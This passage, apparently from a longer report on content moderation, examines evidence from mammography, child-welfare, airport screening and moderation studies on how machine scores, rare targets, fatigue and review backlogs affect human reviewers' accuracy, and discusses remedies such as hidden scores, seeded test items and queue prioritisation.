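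Other causes have little to do with trust. Dismissing false alerts takes time and attention away from the rest of the material. People may rely on a doubtful tool when a case is very uncertain and they have no better evidence. They may also feel less responsible because a machine is checking too, much as people put in less effort when they work in a group.

Alberdi and colleagues call the three routes conjectures and don't estimate how much each contributes. But their argument matters for whether review counts as a second barrier, because a sensible reviewer's errors can depend on the classifier's as much as a lazy reviewer's do. A reviewer who passes every borderline item with a low score will nearly always be right, but will also pass most of the harmful items the classifier missed. Using the score may therefore reduce total errors while making review less independent.

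### Cancers that the program missed

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) reports the clearest experiment on how a missing flag affects reviewers. Twenty film readers each examined 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of which showed cancer. A program marked suspicious areas on a printed copy. The researchers had chosen the films so that the program failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking only the wrong places on 11 and nothing on nine.

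The readers did so badly that the researchers ran a second study to find out whether the films were simply difficult. Nineteen other readers examined the same films without the program's marks. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions in each group.

| Films | Readers with marks | Readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, marked correctly (10) | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place (11) | 53% | 66% |
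| Cancer, no marks (9) | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks (12) | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks (18) | 94% | 88% |

The films were difficult, since readers without marks missed more than half of the nine cancers the program had left unmarked. But readers who could see that the program had found nothing missed 79% of them. The result for marks in the wrong place suggests that a flag raised for the wrong reason can also mislead reviewers.

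However, seeing no marks on the film made readers more accurate on healthy patients. They recalled fewer patients, healthy or not, which fits the idea that they required stronger signs before recalling anyone. That might be a reasonable tradeoff in ordinary screening, where nearly everyone is healthy, but it makes readers a poor backup when the program misses something.

The size of the effect is uncertain because Alberdi and colleagues couldn't assign readers to the two groups at random. They planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with marks also did 9 points worse on the cancers that the program had marked correctly. That difference could be chance, or this group could have been generally less accurate on these films. If it was, the missing marks would account for only about 16 of the 25 points on unmarked cancers. However, the group with marks included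 12 radiologists and the other group included six, so the group with marks was unlikely to be less qualified.

Experienced readers later re-examined the cancers, and the researchers concluded that six of the 30 were probably impossible to see. Excluding those six, readers found 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program's output and 54% without it, a difference of five cancers.

The program also failed far more often than it normally would. All 20 readers had used it in an earlier trial, where it missed at most about a third of the cancers, and the researchers didn't warn them that it would do worse. Only ten readers returned a questionnaire about the new films, and four of them thought the program had missed the same share as before. The experiment is therefore a better guide to what might happen on a platform when a classifier that reviewers have learned to trust misses a new code word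 than to ordinary screening, for which it is a poor guide.

### Helping some readers and hindering others

The earlier trial, which also supplied the evidence that readers and the program miss the same cancers, found no significant effect of the program on average. Each of its 50 readers examined every film twice, once with the program's marks and once without. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether opposite effects had offset each other in the average.

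Each reader's skill was the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy patients the reader wrongly recalled, both measured without the program's marks. Each cancer's difficulty was the share of readers who missed it without the marks. With the program, the 44 less skilled readers found 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), but the six most skilled readers found 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (3.4 to 25.7).

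This means roughly 32 more correct decisions out of nearly 2,000 by the less skilled readers and 13 fewer out of about 90 by the most skilled. A service that measured only average accuracy could conclude that the program did no harm, even though the best readers got worse at the cases where the service most needed them. The program had correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only four of the 15 difficult ones.

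The precise figures make this analysis look stronger than it is. Povyakalo and colleagues decided how to group the readers and the cancers after looking at the results, and they describe the work as exploratory. They also used the same unaided readings both to pick the six best readers and as the baseline for comparison. Some of those six had probably been lucky, so their results would tend to fall on a second reading even if the program had no effect. The researchers think this had little influence, because a reader's skill rating was not significantly correlated with the share of cancers the reader found.

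They found no significant effect when they looked separately at cancers the program had marked correctly and cancers it hadn't. The data therefore can't show that missing marks caused the skilled readers' losses.

### Following wrong advice

Breast-screening readers in these studies saw marks but no recommended decision. Many moderation tools also suggest a decision, for example by showing the reviewer a likely violation to confirm or correct.

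*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested advice of this kind. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and showed them a rating for each that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten of these supplied ratings were correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

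| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the films when the suggestion was wrong. But the table compares bad advice with good advice, which may account for some of the 80% in the middle column, so the drop from no advice to bad advice could be smaller than the table's figures suggest. The radiologists also had more reason to trust the system than its true error rate of 30% in the main part of the test would justify.

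In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI wrongly reported an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23% of scans as unremarkable, down from 63% without it. For moderately experienced readers the figure fell from 60% to 47%, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 63%. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, so this is weak evidence that the AI's errors don't influence very experienced readers. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes chest X-ray research in which even experts followed incorrect advice. In that research, telling clinicians that the system was unreliable did not stop them from following it.

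Wrong advice can also change what people do about a case without changing how they describe it. Trainees in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* rated breast images and separately chose how to manage each patient, sometimes after seeing a wrong risk estimate. In 19.4% of the cases they had rated correctly, they changed the patient's management to match the wrong estimate. They gave a wrong rating but chose the right management in 4.3% of evaluations. A content reviewer might recognise a serious threat but decline to escalate it because the score is low. An operator that checks only whether reviewers chose the right policy label would miss this error.

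### Results from ordinary screening

Laboratory studies contain more machine errors than ordinary practice does, so they can make a useful tool look dangerous. The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in ordinary breast screening with about 106,000 women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every woman's mammograms. In the AI group, software scored the mammograms first, and the score determined whether one radiologist or two would read them. The radiologists in this group could also see the software's assessment.

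The trial's final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, focused on interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors find between screening rounds, including some that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 per 1,000 in the comparison group. The difference could be due to chance, but the result showed that AI support was not substantially worse.

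This is good evidence that showing readers a machine's assessment doesn't have to make a screening service worse overall. It doesn't rule out automation bias, because readers could detect fewer of the cancers the software missed but more than make up for it by detecting more of those it found. The software was also much newer than the program in the British studies, which averaged about two marks per case.

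An operator that shows reviewers only flagged items can take little reassurance from the trial, because at least one radiologist read every woman's films, however low the score (v = 1 in the terms used earlier).

### Experiments closer to moderation

The best evidence from professional moderators is reassuring but covers only part of the problem. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) studied 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat, who each judged 2,400 posts in three sets of 800. One set showed only the post, another added the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, and the third highlighted the words that supposedly made it hateful and explained their role. In each set, 10% of the posts were harmless. In the two sets with explanations, another 10% were hateful but came with a wrong explanation.

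Neither kind of explanation significantly changed the moderators' accuracy, even on the harmless posts or those with wrong explanations. With 80 harmless posts per moderator in each set, the researchers had about 2,000 decisions to compare, so a drop in accuracy as large as the one among Dratsch's radiologists would have been obvious. The highlights saved 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of the average time. In a later survey, 60% of the moderators reported using the highlights consistently, whereas 92% ignored the general policy rules or looked at them only when in doubt.

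However, the instructions told moderators that each post had already "been reported as potentially harmful". Because no moderators reviewed posts without being told this, the experiment tested the effect of adding an explanation to a flag, not the effect of the flag itself. The measure of accuracy is also rough, because Calabrese and colleagues compared professional moderators' decisions with crowd workers' labels, and the crowd workers may have been wrong where the two groups disagreed.

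A larger experiment shows a stronger effect, though among ordinary users who report posts. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) analysed the responses of 450 people in Germany. Each person saw a feed of 12 posts, two of them illegal, and had to report the illegal posts and choose the right provision of German law. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none selected in advance. In both groups with AI, the advice was right for one illegal post and wrong for the other.

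When the AI was wrong, 46% of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74% of those who saw arguments on both sides. People did worse when the AI's mistake was plausible than when it suggested a provision that had nothing to do with the post, presumably because they could see that the unrelated provision was wrong. Reviewers may therefore be least likely to correct a classifier's convincing errors.

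The study provides little evidence about wrong flags on harmless posts. Sekwenz and colleagues excluded people who reported any of the ten harmless posts, and the AI's only mistakes were about which law a post broke. Participants also had no training and judged only two illegal posts each, so trained reviewers might do better.

Even good advice can introduce a bias. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) asked 50 users of consumer platforms to judge disputes between customers and merchants from Dianping, a Chinese review site. Half saw suggestions labelled as AI output, which the researchers had actually written from the verdicts of the site's volunteer moderators. The researchers also altered some disputes, for example by adding a threat, an offer of compensation or a dead link to one side's statement.

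Without suggestions, participants leaned towards the merchant when a dispute contained a threat, an offer of compensation, technical language, extra text or an appeal to the rules. The supposed AI advice strengthened the bias from appeals to the rules but reduced the other four. It also created a new bias towards the merchant when the dispute contained the empty links. One participant assumed that the AI had verified the links.

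Reviewers could make the same mistake by assuming that a classifier has checked something it never examined. But the study was small, asked people to judge which side of a commercial dispute was more credible, and didn't test wrong suggestions. It is better evidence that advice changes judgement than of how much advice would change a moderator's decisions about harmful content.

### When people overrule a wrong score

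People sometimes notice that a score is wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child-welfare hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report of possible abuse or neglect needs an investigation. A tool combines hundreds of pieces of government data about the family into one risk score, and official guidelines strongly encourage an investigation for the highest scores.

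For a time, the tool miscalculated some of its inputs, so it showed wrong scores for real cases. Staff went against the tool's recommendation more often when the score was wrong. They also sent some low-scoring cases for investigation, drawing on their experience and on information the score did not reflect, according to a summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*.

Staff could do this because they had more information than the score. They had heard from the person who made the report, and they could open the county's records, which still held the correct information about the family's history with child-welfare services even when the tool had miscalculated it. The error affected the score but not the evidence that staff used to check it.

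This evidence comes from real work with serious consequences, so it helps balance the laboratory studies. However, it covers only one office and one kind of software fault. The wrong scores were also not assigned at random, so the affected cases may have differed from the others in ways that made staff more cautious.

Some moderation work resembles the hotline. OpenAI's reviewers can examine the surrounding conversation and the account's pattern of behaviour, so they may see that a score is wrong. A reviewer who gets only a single post and a score has much less to check the score against. Providing the user's report, the earlier messages and the account's history would probably make that reviewer's judgement more independent than another warning about automation bias would. The extra material has to come from outside the classifier's output, because a summary written by the same model could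 repeat its mistake.

### Which remedies have evidence

Telling people to judge before they look at the machine's answer doesn't seem to be enough to keep it from influencing them. The readers in the 2004 mammography study were told to examine the films in the normal way before looking at the program's output, and they still did worse on the cancers it missed. They didn't have to record a decision first, which would be a stricter test.

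Alberdi and colleagues doubt that even a recorded first decision would always work. It might keep people searching thoroughly, but they could still give a cautious "no" at first and wait to see whether the machine gave a different answer. It would also take time. The Snapchat moderators spent about 18 seconds on each post, so an extra five-second step would add more than a quarter to that. But recording the first decision lets an operator count how often reviewers change a right answer to a wrong one after seeing the score.

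Hiding the score removes its influence, and the 2004 study suggests that this would help reviewers catch items the classifier missed. But it would also remove useful information. Without the program's marks, readers called back more healthy patients, and the less skilled readers in the earlier trial found slightly fewer of the easier cancers. None of the moderation experiments tested hidden scores directly.

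Hiding the score doesn't hide the flag, because reviewers know that the items in the queue were flagged. An operator could disguise the flags by mixing in unflagged items, but adding 10,000 random ones in the running example would double the reviewers' work and turn up about two harmful items.

Score-blind review makes more sense for user reports. When a reported item has a low score, human review can act as a second barrier against missed harm, but this is also when seeing the score is most likely to discourage the reviewer from acting. The operator would lose little by hiding the score, since the reviewer still has the post and the user's complaint. Review still won't be fully independent, because some items are hard for both people and software.

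Showing arguments on both sides has the best direct evidence, from the 2026 reporting experiment, but it also has drawbacks. When the AI was right, people who saw arguments on both sides chose the correct provision 82.0% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those who saw a single suggestion, although this difference could be due to chance. The typical decision also took about 16% longer with arguments on both sides. If the experiment's accuracy figures are right, the two-sided format does better overall once the AI is wrong in more than about one case in seven.

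That format did not improve the quality of the reasons people gave for their reports. It also would not help with most unflagged posts, because a system that detects no problem with a post would not normally produce arguments about it. An operator would have to generate arguments for every reported item, including those with low scores.

Any of these remedies is easy to test on a live service. The operator could take harmful items with known answers and randomly vary whether reviewers see a low score or no score. Random assignment would keep the difficulty of the items roughly equal in both groups, so a difference in miss rates would measure the score's effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the miss rate from 10% to 20%, the operator would need about 200 decisions in each group, or somewhat more if the same reviewers judge many items. It should run the same test with harmless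 items and high scores, since a reviewer who isn't misled by a low score on a harmful item may still be misled by a high score on a harmless one.

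## Does attention fail when harmful items are rare?

The experiments on flags tested how people judge individual items, but a reviewer at work judges hundreds of items in a shift, and 92% of those in the running example are harmless. Saying that such a reviewer "stops paying attention" can mean three different things. The vigilance decrement is the decline in detecting rare signals as a monitoring task goes on. The prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a larger share of targets when they are rare, even early in a shift. The false-alarm effect is the tendency to respond slowly, or not at all, to alerts that are usually wrong. The classifier's threshold influences the prevalence and false-alarm effects, while the operator can influence the vigilance decrement by deciding how long people work.

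### Hours on the task

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers missed more submarines the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist N. H. Mackworth to investigate. In experiments he published in 1948, observers watched a hand like a clock's for two hours and reported when it jumped two positions instead of one. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. In later experiments, accuracy typically stopped falling within 20 to 35 minutes.

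Observers can detect fewer signals because they get worse at telling signals from everything else (lower sensitivity) or because they want stronger evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions in which sensitivity fell by an average of 0.71 on a standardised scale, a fairly large effect. But Klein and Feltmate note that researchers have since challenged the conclusion that sensitivity falls. False alarms are so rare in many of the experiments that sensitivity is hard to measure, and some observers may just have looked away for a while.

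Mackworth's observers had one brief chance to see each jump, whereas a post normally stays on the screen until the reviewer decides. This difference probably matters a lot. By the 1970s the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detections don't decline over time when the signal stays in view.

In *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024) tested this in ordinary English screening. The 360 experts read the mammograms of 1.07 million women and chose their own pace and breaks. The share of cancers they found did not change detectably over 200 women in a row. They got faster, from 74 seconds per woman to 55, and recalled fewer women for further tests (4.66% at the start and 3.24% at the end). In half of the trial, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders and both showed this pattern, so easier cases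 at the end of a batch can't explain it.

That is strong evidence against a large decline, but a modest one is still possible. The confidence interval is consistent with the odds of finding a cancer falling by about a fifth over 200 women. An earlier Norwegian study, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues discuss, found about 5% fewer cancers and 19% fewer false alarms over the first 100 cases.

Airport screeners have less control over their pace. In *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues let 22 screeners inspect X-ray images of bags for up to an hour, instead of the 20 minutes that EU rules allow. The share of test items the screeners found held steady at low and average workloads but fell over time at high ones. In an earlier airport study by Meuter and Lacherez, screeners handling more than 5.4 images a minute found 94% of test items at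 first, 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

Moderators seem to fall between the radiologists and the screeners. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) cites a workload of 600 to 800 items a day, or fewer than two a minute. The University of Queensland (2025) reports that moderators in India routinely received around 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, or about three a minute. Both rates are below 5.4 a minute, but the shifts are far longer than half an hour, and judging a conversation may take more thought than checking a suitcase. A reviewer who can slow down and take breaks probably loses little accuracy from time on the task alone, but this is less clear for a reviewer with a quota.

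### Rare targets

Letting people take their time does not remove the prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools among other objects on a noisy background. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Professionals show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied mammogram readers in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*. According to *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, the readers missed 30% of cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in a setting where cancer was common. Some of that difference may come from people behaving differently when they know they are being tested. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that airport security officers are also susceptible.

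*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis of 62 comparisons from 29 publications, is the best summary of this research. It found that when targets are rare, people require much more evidence before reporting one (a stricter criterion), with no consistent change in their ability to tell targets from non-targets (sensitivity). Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. The meta-analysis may overestimate the average effect, because smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

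In the running example, the classifier raises the share of harmful items from 0.1% overall to 8% in the review queue, which should make reviewers more willing to call an item harmful. But 8% is still low compared with the common-target condition in these experiments, where about half of the images contained a target.

The effect may not run in the same direction in moderation. Finding a two-second violation in a long video is a search task, but judging a short post is closer to sorting items into categories. Caruso and colleagues report that people in sorting experiments without feedback have sometimes broadened a category as it became rarer. A reviewer who rarely sees a real threat might therefore start to count rude remarks as threats. People who are told after every item whether they were right tend instead to become stricter about what belongs in the category. Moderators probably learn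 the right answer for only a small share of their decisions, so the search experiments may overstate how much harm moderators miss because it is rare.

Some kinds of harm can be very rare even in a queue where harmful items overall are not. Players of a baggage-screening game found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Suppose ten of the 800 harmful items in the running example's queue are credible attack plans. They would make up only 0.1% of what reviewers see. An operator could raise that share by sending suspected attack plans to a separate queue. If that queue held 100 items, including all ten plans, the share would be 10%.

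### Alerts that are usually wrong

Engineers often set alarms to go off at the slightest deviation, because they worry more about missing an emergency than about false alarms. Most of the alarms then turn out to be false. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes the "cry wolf" result, in which people trust the alarm less and respond more slowly and less often.

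Much of the field evidence comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. Some of the studies linked frequent, unspecific alerts to staff ignoring alarms. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* reports a survey in which 93% of intensive care nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The figure is self-reported and doesn't show how many of the alarms mattered.

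Driving experiments have given less consistent results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* found that participants ignored warnings whether the system was fairly reliable or not, and it cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. One of the earlier studies found a benefit from false alarms, because drivers who ignored an unreliable system suffered less when it missed a hazard. Similarly, reviewers who distrust the classifier may release more of the harmful items it flags, but they may also be less likely to treat a low score on a user-reported item as proof that the item is harmless.

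A nurse can silence an alarm, but a reviewer has to decide on every item in the queue. If the cry-wolf effect occurs in content moderation, reviewers will probably glance at an item and release it. The effect would also be hard to separate from the prevalence effect, because when every item in the queue is flagged, saying that 8% of items are harmful is the same as saying that 92% of flags are false alarms.

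### How the threshold changes the reviewer

The lower threshold in the running example put 900 harmful items in the queue. The calculation assumed that reviewers stayed just as accurate when harmful items made up a smaller share of the queue. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this kind of judgement, lets us drop that assumption.

Let H be the share of harmful items that a reviewer catches and F the share of harmless items that the reviewer wrongly upholds. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Then

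sensitivity = z(H) − z(F)

criterion = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2.

With H at 90% and F at 5%, sensitivity is 2.93 and the criterion is 0.18. Suppose the lower share of harmful items in the queue makes reviewers less willing to call an item harmful, raising the criterion by 0.3 and leaving sensitivity unchanged. H then falls to 83.7% and F to 2.6%. The 0.3 is invented, but it is well within the range of laboratory results. If sensitivity stayed constant in the 2005 experiment, the rise in misses from 7% to 30% would correspond to a criterion shift of about 0.95.

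| | Original threshold | Lower threshold, same criterion | Lower threshold, stricter criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful share of the queue | 8% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Reviewers' miss rate | 10% | 10% | 16.3% |
| Harmful items getting through | 280 | 190 | 247 |
| Harmless items penalised | 460 | 1,500 | About 780 |

The lower threshold still reduces missed harm, but by 33 items instead of 90. If reviewers' miss rate reached 20%, they would stop 720 of the 900 harmful items, the same number as before, and the operator would have tripled their work without reducing missed harm. However, the stricter criterion roughly halves the number of wrongful penalties. Dilution can therefore make review a weaker barrier against missed harm but a stronger one against wrongful enforcement.

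The classifier's false alarms about other people's posts can make a reviewer more likely to release a harmful one. The earlier calculations left out this form of dependence.

The effect may carry over to user reports. The National Academies say that people in vigilance experiments who first trained with frequent signals did better later, whether signals were then common or rare. Caruso and colleagues describe a similar result in visual search, where a short burst of common targets with feedback made people readier to report the rare ones that followed. By the same logic, a reviewer who spends the morning on a queue with very few harmful items might be too reluctant to uphold user reports in the afternoon. The classifier's threshold would then affect the second barrier even if every report reached a person and the reviewer never saw a score. This is speculative, and an operator could avoid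 the problem by giving user reports to a separate team.

### The missing data on moderators

No published study seems to measure how professional moderators' accuracy changes over a shift or with the share of harmful items in their queue. Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) say in *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* that little data exists on whether working conditions affect moderators' decisions.

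Their own interviews and observations in India suggest that pressure to work quickly distorts review. One moderator skipped items flagged for reduced visibility, because reducing visibility took four steps and removing a post took only two. Another followed her supervisor's instruction to ignore context and remove the words that the software had highlighted. These cases illustrate how targets can affect review, but they don't provide an error rate, and both moderators' behaviour may have had nothing to do with attention.

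Other research on moderators is related but doesn't answer the question. In the Snapchat experiment on explanations, about 90% of the posts were hateful, nearly the reverse of the running example's queue. TaskUs' *The Hidden Impact of Misinformation on Moderators*, an outsourcing company's summary of its own research, reports that professional moderators rated claims as more accurate after seeing them repeatedly, and that prompts to think about accuracy helped. This is an effect of exposure on judgement, but it comes from repeated false claims rather than from harmful items being rare.

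For now, the mammography and baggage studies are the best guide to the effects of time on the task. The experiments on rare targets are a reason to measure reviewers' miss rate at the prevalence they face in their work, because the miss rate from a training test in which half of the items are harmful could be far too low.

### Seeded test items

Operators could collect much of the missing data themselves by adding known harmful items, called seeded test items, to a reviewer's ordinary work. Many airports already do this with threat image projection. Software adds a prerecorded image of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a randomly chosen passenger's bag, then records whether the screener finds it. Hofer and Schwaninger (2005) explain in *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* that the screener gets a message after each hit or miss, and also after raising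 an alarm about something the software didn't add.

In the four-month airport study, screeners in the longer sessions each saw an average of 287 test images among about 13,000 bags, or 2.2%. Buser and colleagues knew which bags contained a test item, so they could calculate detection rates by time and workload.

A moderation team could do the same. To compare the first hour of people's shifts with the last, it would need about 200 seeded items in each hour, spread across the team, as in the test of hidden scores. Judging an individual reviewer is harder, because each sees few seeded items and some are more difficult than others. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend pooling many results and using a large, representative library of items.

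Seeded items measure how well reviewers recognise the kinds of harm that the operator thought to include. They don't show how often real harm reaches a reviewer, because the operator puts the test items in the queue. In the earlier notation, they help to estimate r but not v. Airport screeners might score well on seeded items even where real security is poor. Screeners in the studies above found around 90% of projected threats, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite an undercover operation in which screeners missed over 70% of mock knives, guns and explosives. The two kinds of test used different items and conditions, so the gap can't be attributed to projection alone.

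Seeding also raises prevalence, so it might improve detection as well as measure it, but the evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies in one set of experiments. Only short periods in which targets were common and searchers received feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found that spreading test targets through a letter-search task reduced misses, but mostly for the kinds of target that the tests included. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, inserted test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

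Restoring the diluted queue in the running example to 8% harmful items would take about 1,700 seeded items, nearly twice the number of real harmful ones, and reviewers would have to look at all of them. The 19 US moderators surveyed in *I've Seen Enough* (2025) already reported spending an average of 4.7 hours a day sorting potentially distressing images. Seeding a few hundred items to measure performance seems easier to justify than seeding thousands to keep reviewers alert.

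Operators may do best to put some of those seeds in the random samples they use to find the classifier's misses. Only 1 in 4,950 unflagged items in the running example is harmful, a far lower rate than in most prevalence experiments, so a person checking 100 an hour would meet one about every 50 hours. If the checkers missed 30% of the harmful items, the operator would estimate that the classifier had missed 140 items instead of 200, and that its miss rate was 15% instead of 20%. If seeds of similar difficulty revealed the checkers' 30% miss rate, the operator could divide 140 by 0.7 to recover the true figure of 200.

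## Do long review queues make both barriers fail together?

In the running example, reviewers get through the whole queue and waiting does no harm. Neither is true when flags arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. Harmless posts that the classifier flags by mistake then take up time reviewers need for harmful ones, so one fault can weaken both safeguards.

### How a backlog builds up

Suppose the million items in the running example arrive in one day, and the reviewers can handle 10,500 items a day. The classifier normally flags 10,000, so they can keep up. Then an update makes it flag 2,000 more harmless items, perhaps because it misclassifies a popular joke as a threat. It still flags 800 of the 1,000 harmful items, so an operator that tracks only the classifier's misses would not notice the problem.

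The reviewers now receive 12,000 flags a day, and the backlog grows by 1,500 a day. After a week it reaches 10,500 items, a full day's work. If reviewers take items in order of arrival,

wait in days = 1,500 × days since the fault began ÷ 10,500.

A new flag waits one day after a week and more than four days after a month.

Delays continue after engineers repair the classifier. If they fix it after a week, reviewers need another 21 days to clear the backlog, because they have time for only 500 extra items a day. Two weeks after the repair, a new flag still waits eight hours. An investigator who tested the classifier that day would find it working normally and might blame slow reviewers for a delay that began with a software update three weeks earlier.

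If the service can't add reviewers, it might let flagged items expire after a day in the queue. Once the backlog reaches that limit, one flag in eight expires, including 100 of the 800 harmful items. Reviewers see the other 700 and confirm 630, so 370 harmful items get through each day, up from 280.

The reviewers could also keep up by spending 12.5% less time on each item. For the Snapchat moderators described earlier, that would mean cutting 18 seconds to just under 16. If working faster raised the reviewers' miss rate from 10% to 15%, 320 harmful items would get through. The miss rate would have to pass 21% before working faster let more harmful items through than leaving some items to expire.

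Queues slow down even before flags exceed capacity, because items arrive in bursts. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built to test changes to its review system. It replays past items, the views they collected and the reviewers' schedules. In one example, planners consider moving a queue to reviewers in Texas. Available reviewer time stays at 1,660 hours while the work rises from 1,601 hours to 1,653, so reviewers are busy 99.6% of the time instead of 96.4%. The average time from arrival to decision rises about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343.

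Spare time fell from 59 hours to 7, which left little time to handle a burst. Makhijani and colleagues call their plots directional only, and the sevenfold figure probably deserves the same caution. But the reviewers in the running example are busy 95% of the time even before the fault, so an increase much smaller than 2,000 flags could cause long waits.

A single event can also fill the queue with both classifier flags and user reports. At Facebook, a classifier's flag and each user's report create separate review jobs, so two reports about one post can create two jobs. If thousands of people shared footage of an attack, flags and reports would rise together when a quick decision matters most.

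### Which items wait longest

Most large services don't review flags in order of arrival. Suppose reviewers in the overloaded example always take the highest-scoring item next, and 20 of the 800 flagged harmful items are among the 1,500 lowest-scoring flags. Reviewers promptly open the other 10,500 flags, which include 780 harmful items, and confirm 702 of those items as harmful.

| What the service does | Harmful items getting through each day |
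|---|---|
| No fault, everything reviewed | 280 |
| Ranks by score and never reaches the lowest 1,500 | 298 |
| Hurries, with a miss rate of 15% | 320 |
| Reviews in order of arrival and drops items after a day | 370 |

Ranking by score nearly cancels out the overload, but it leaves the 20 low-scoring items unreviewed while the fault lasts, because another 10,500 higher-scoring flags arrive every day. Reviewers would see seven in eight of those 20 items if they worked in order of arrival. The low-scoring items are probably also the kinds of harm that the classifier is worse at detecting, such as posts that use a new code word. Review therefore fails most often on the items that the classifier only just caught.

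The effect on user reports is worse. In the extended example, reviewers stopped 90 of the 100 missed items that users reported. Suppose the service puts these reports in the same queue as the flags and ranks everything by score. The reported items scored below the threshold, so they go to the bottom. Before the fault, reviewers had time for all 10,100 items, including these. During the fault, reviewers reach none of the reported items, and the number of harmful items getting through rises from 190 to 298.

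The classifier's extra false alarms have now disabled the barrier meant to catch its misses. The share of missed items that reach a reviewer (v in the earlier notation) has dropped from 0.5 to 0, even though users report as many items as before and reviewers are just as accurate.

Reserving enough reviewer time for those 100 reports would bring the total back to about 210. (Most real reports concern harmless items, so a real service would have to reserve much more.)

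Actual ranking formulas use more than a score. Makhijani and colleagues describe "review value", an estimate of how many bad experiences a review prevents for the effort it takes. A simple version depends on an item's predicted views, its severity and the time a reviewer needs. This makes sense for a post that may reach millions of people, but a threat that only its target will read has few predicted views, so it needs a high severity estimate to rank near the top.

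They also simulated a formula that stops items from waiting forever:

priority = chance of escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time.

A classifier estimates the chance of escalation. When α is zero, only this estimate counts. As α increases, fewer items exceed their time limit, but the items that need escalation wait longer.

A service can rank its queues or guarantee each group of queues a share of reviewers' time. Makhijani and colleagues warn that strict ranking can easily leave a queue with little or no review if its reviewers are also qualified to work on a more important one. They compared strict ranking with a 60:40 split in a simulation of 51 queues. Strict ranking produced more review value when reviewers were scarce, but the split did better when there were more of them.

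This is a real objection to reserving time for user reports, because the reserve does the most harm when the service is overloaded. But review value depends partly on the software's predictions, so it may be too low for reports about items the software missed.

### Sending fewer items to review when the queue is long

A fixed threshold sends every item above it to review whether ten items are waiting or 10,000. In *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, Lykouris and Weng (2024) propose an algorithm that takes account of the queue. They note in a footnote that in 2023 Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts per reviewer.

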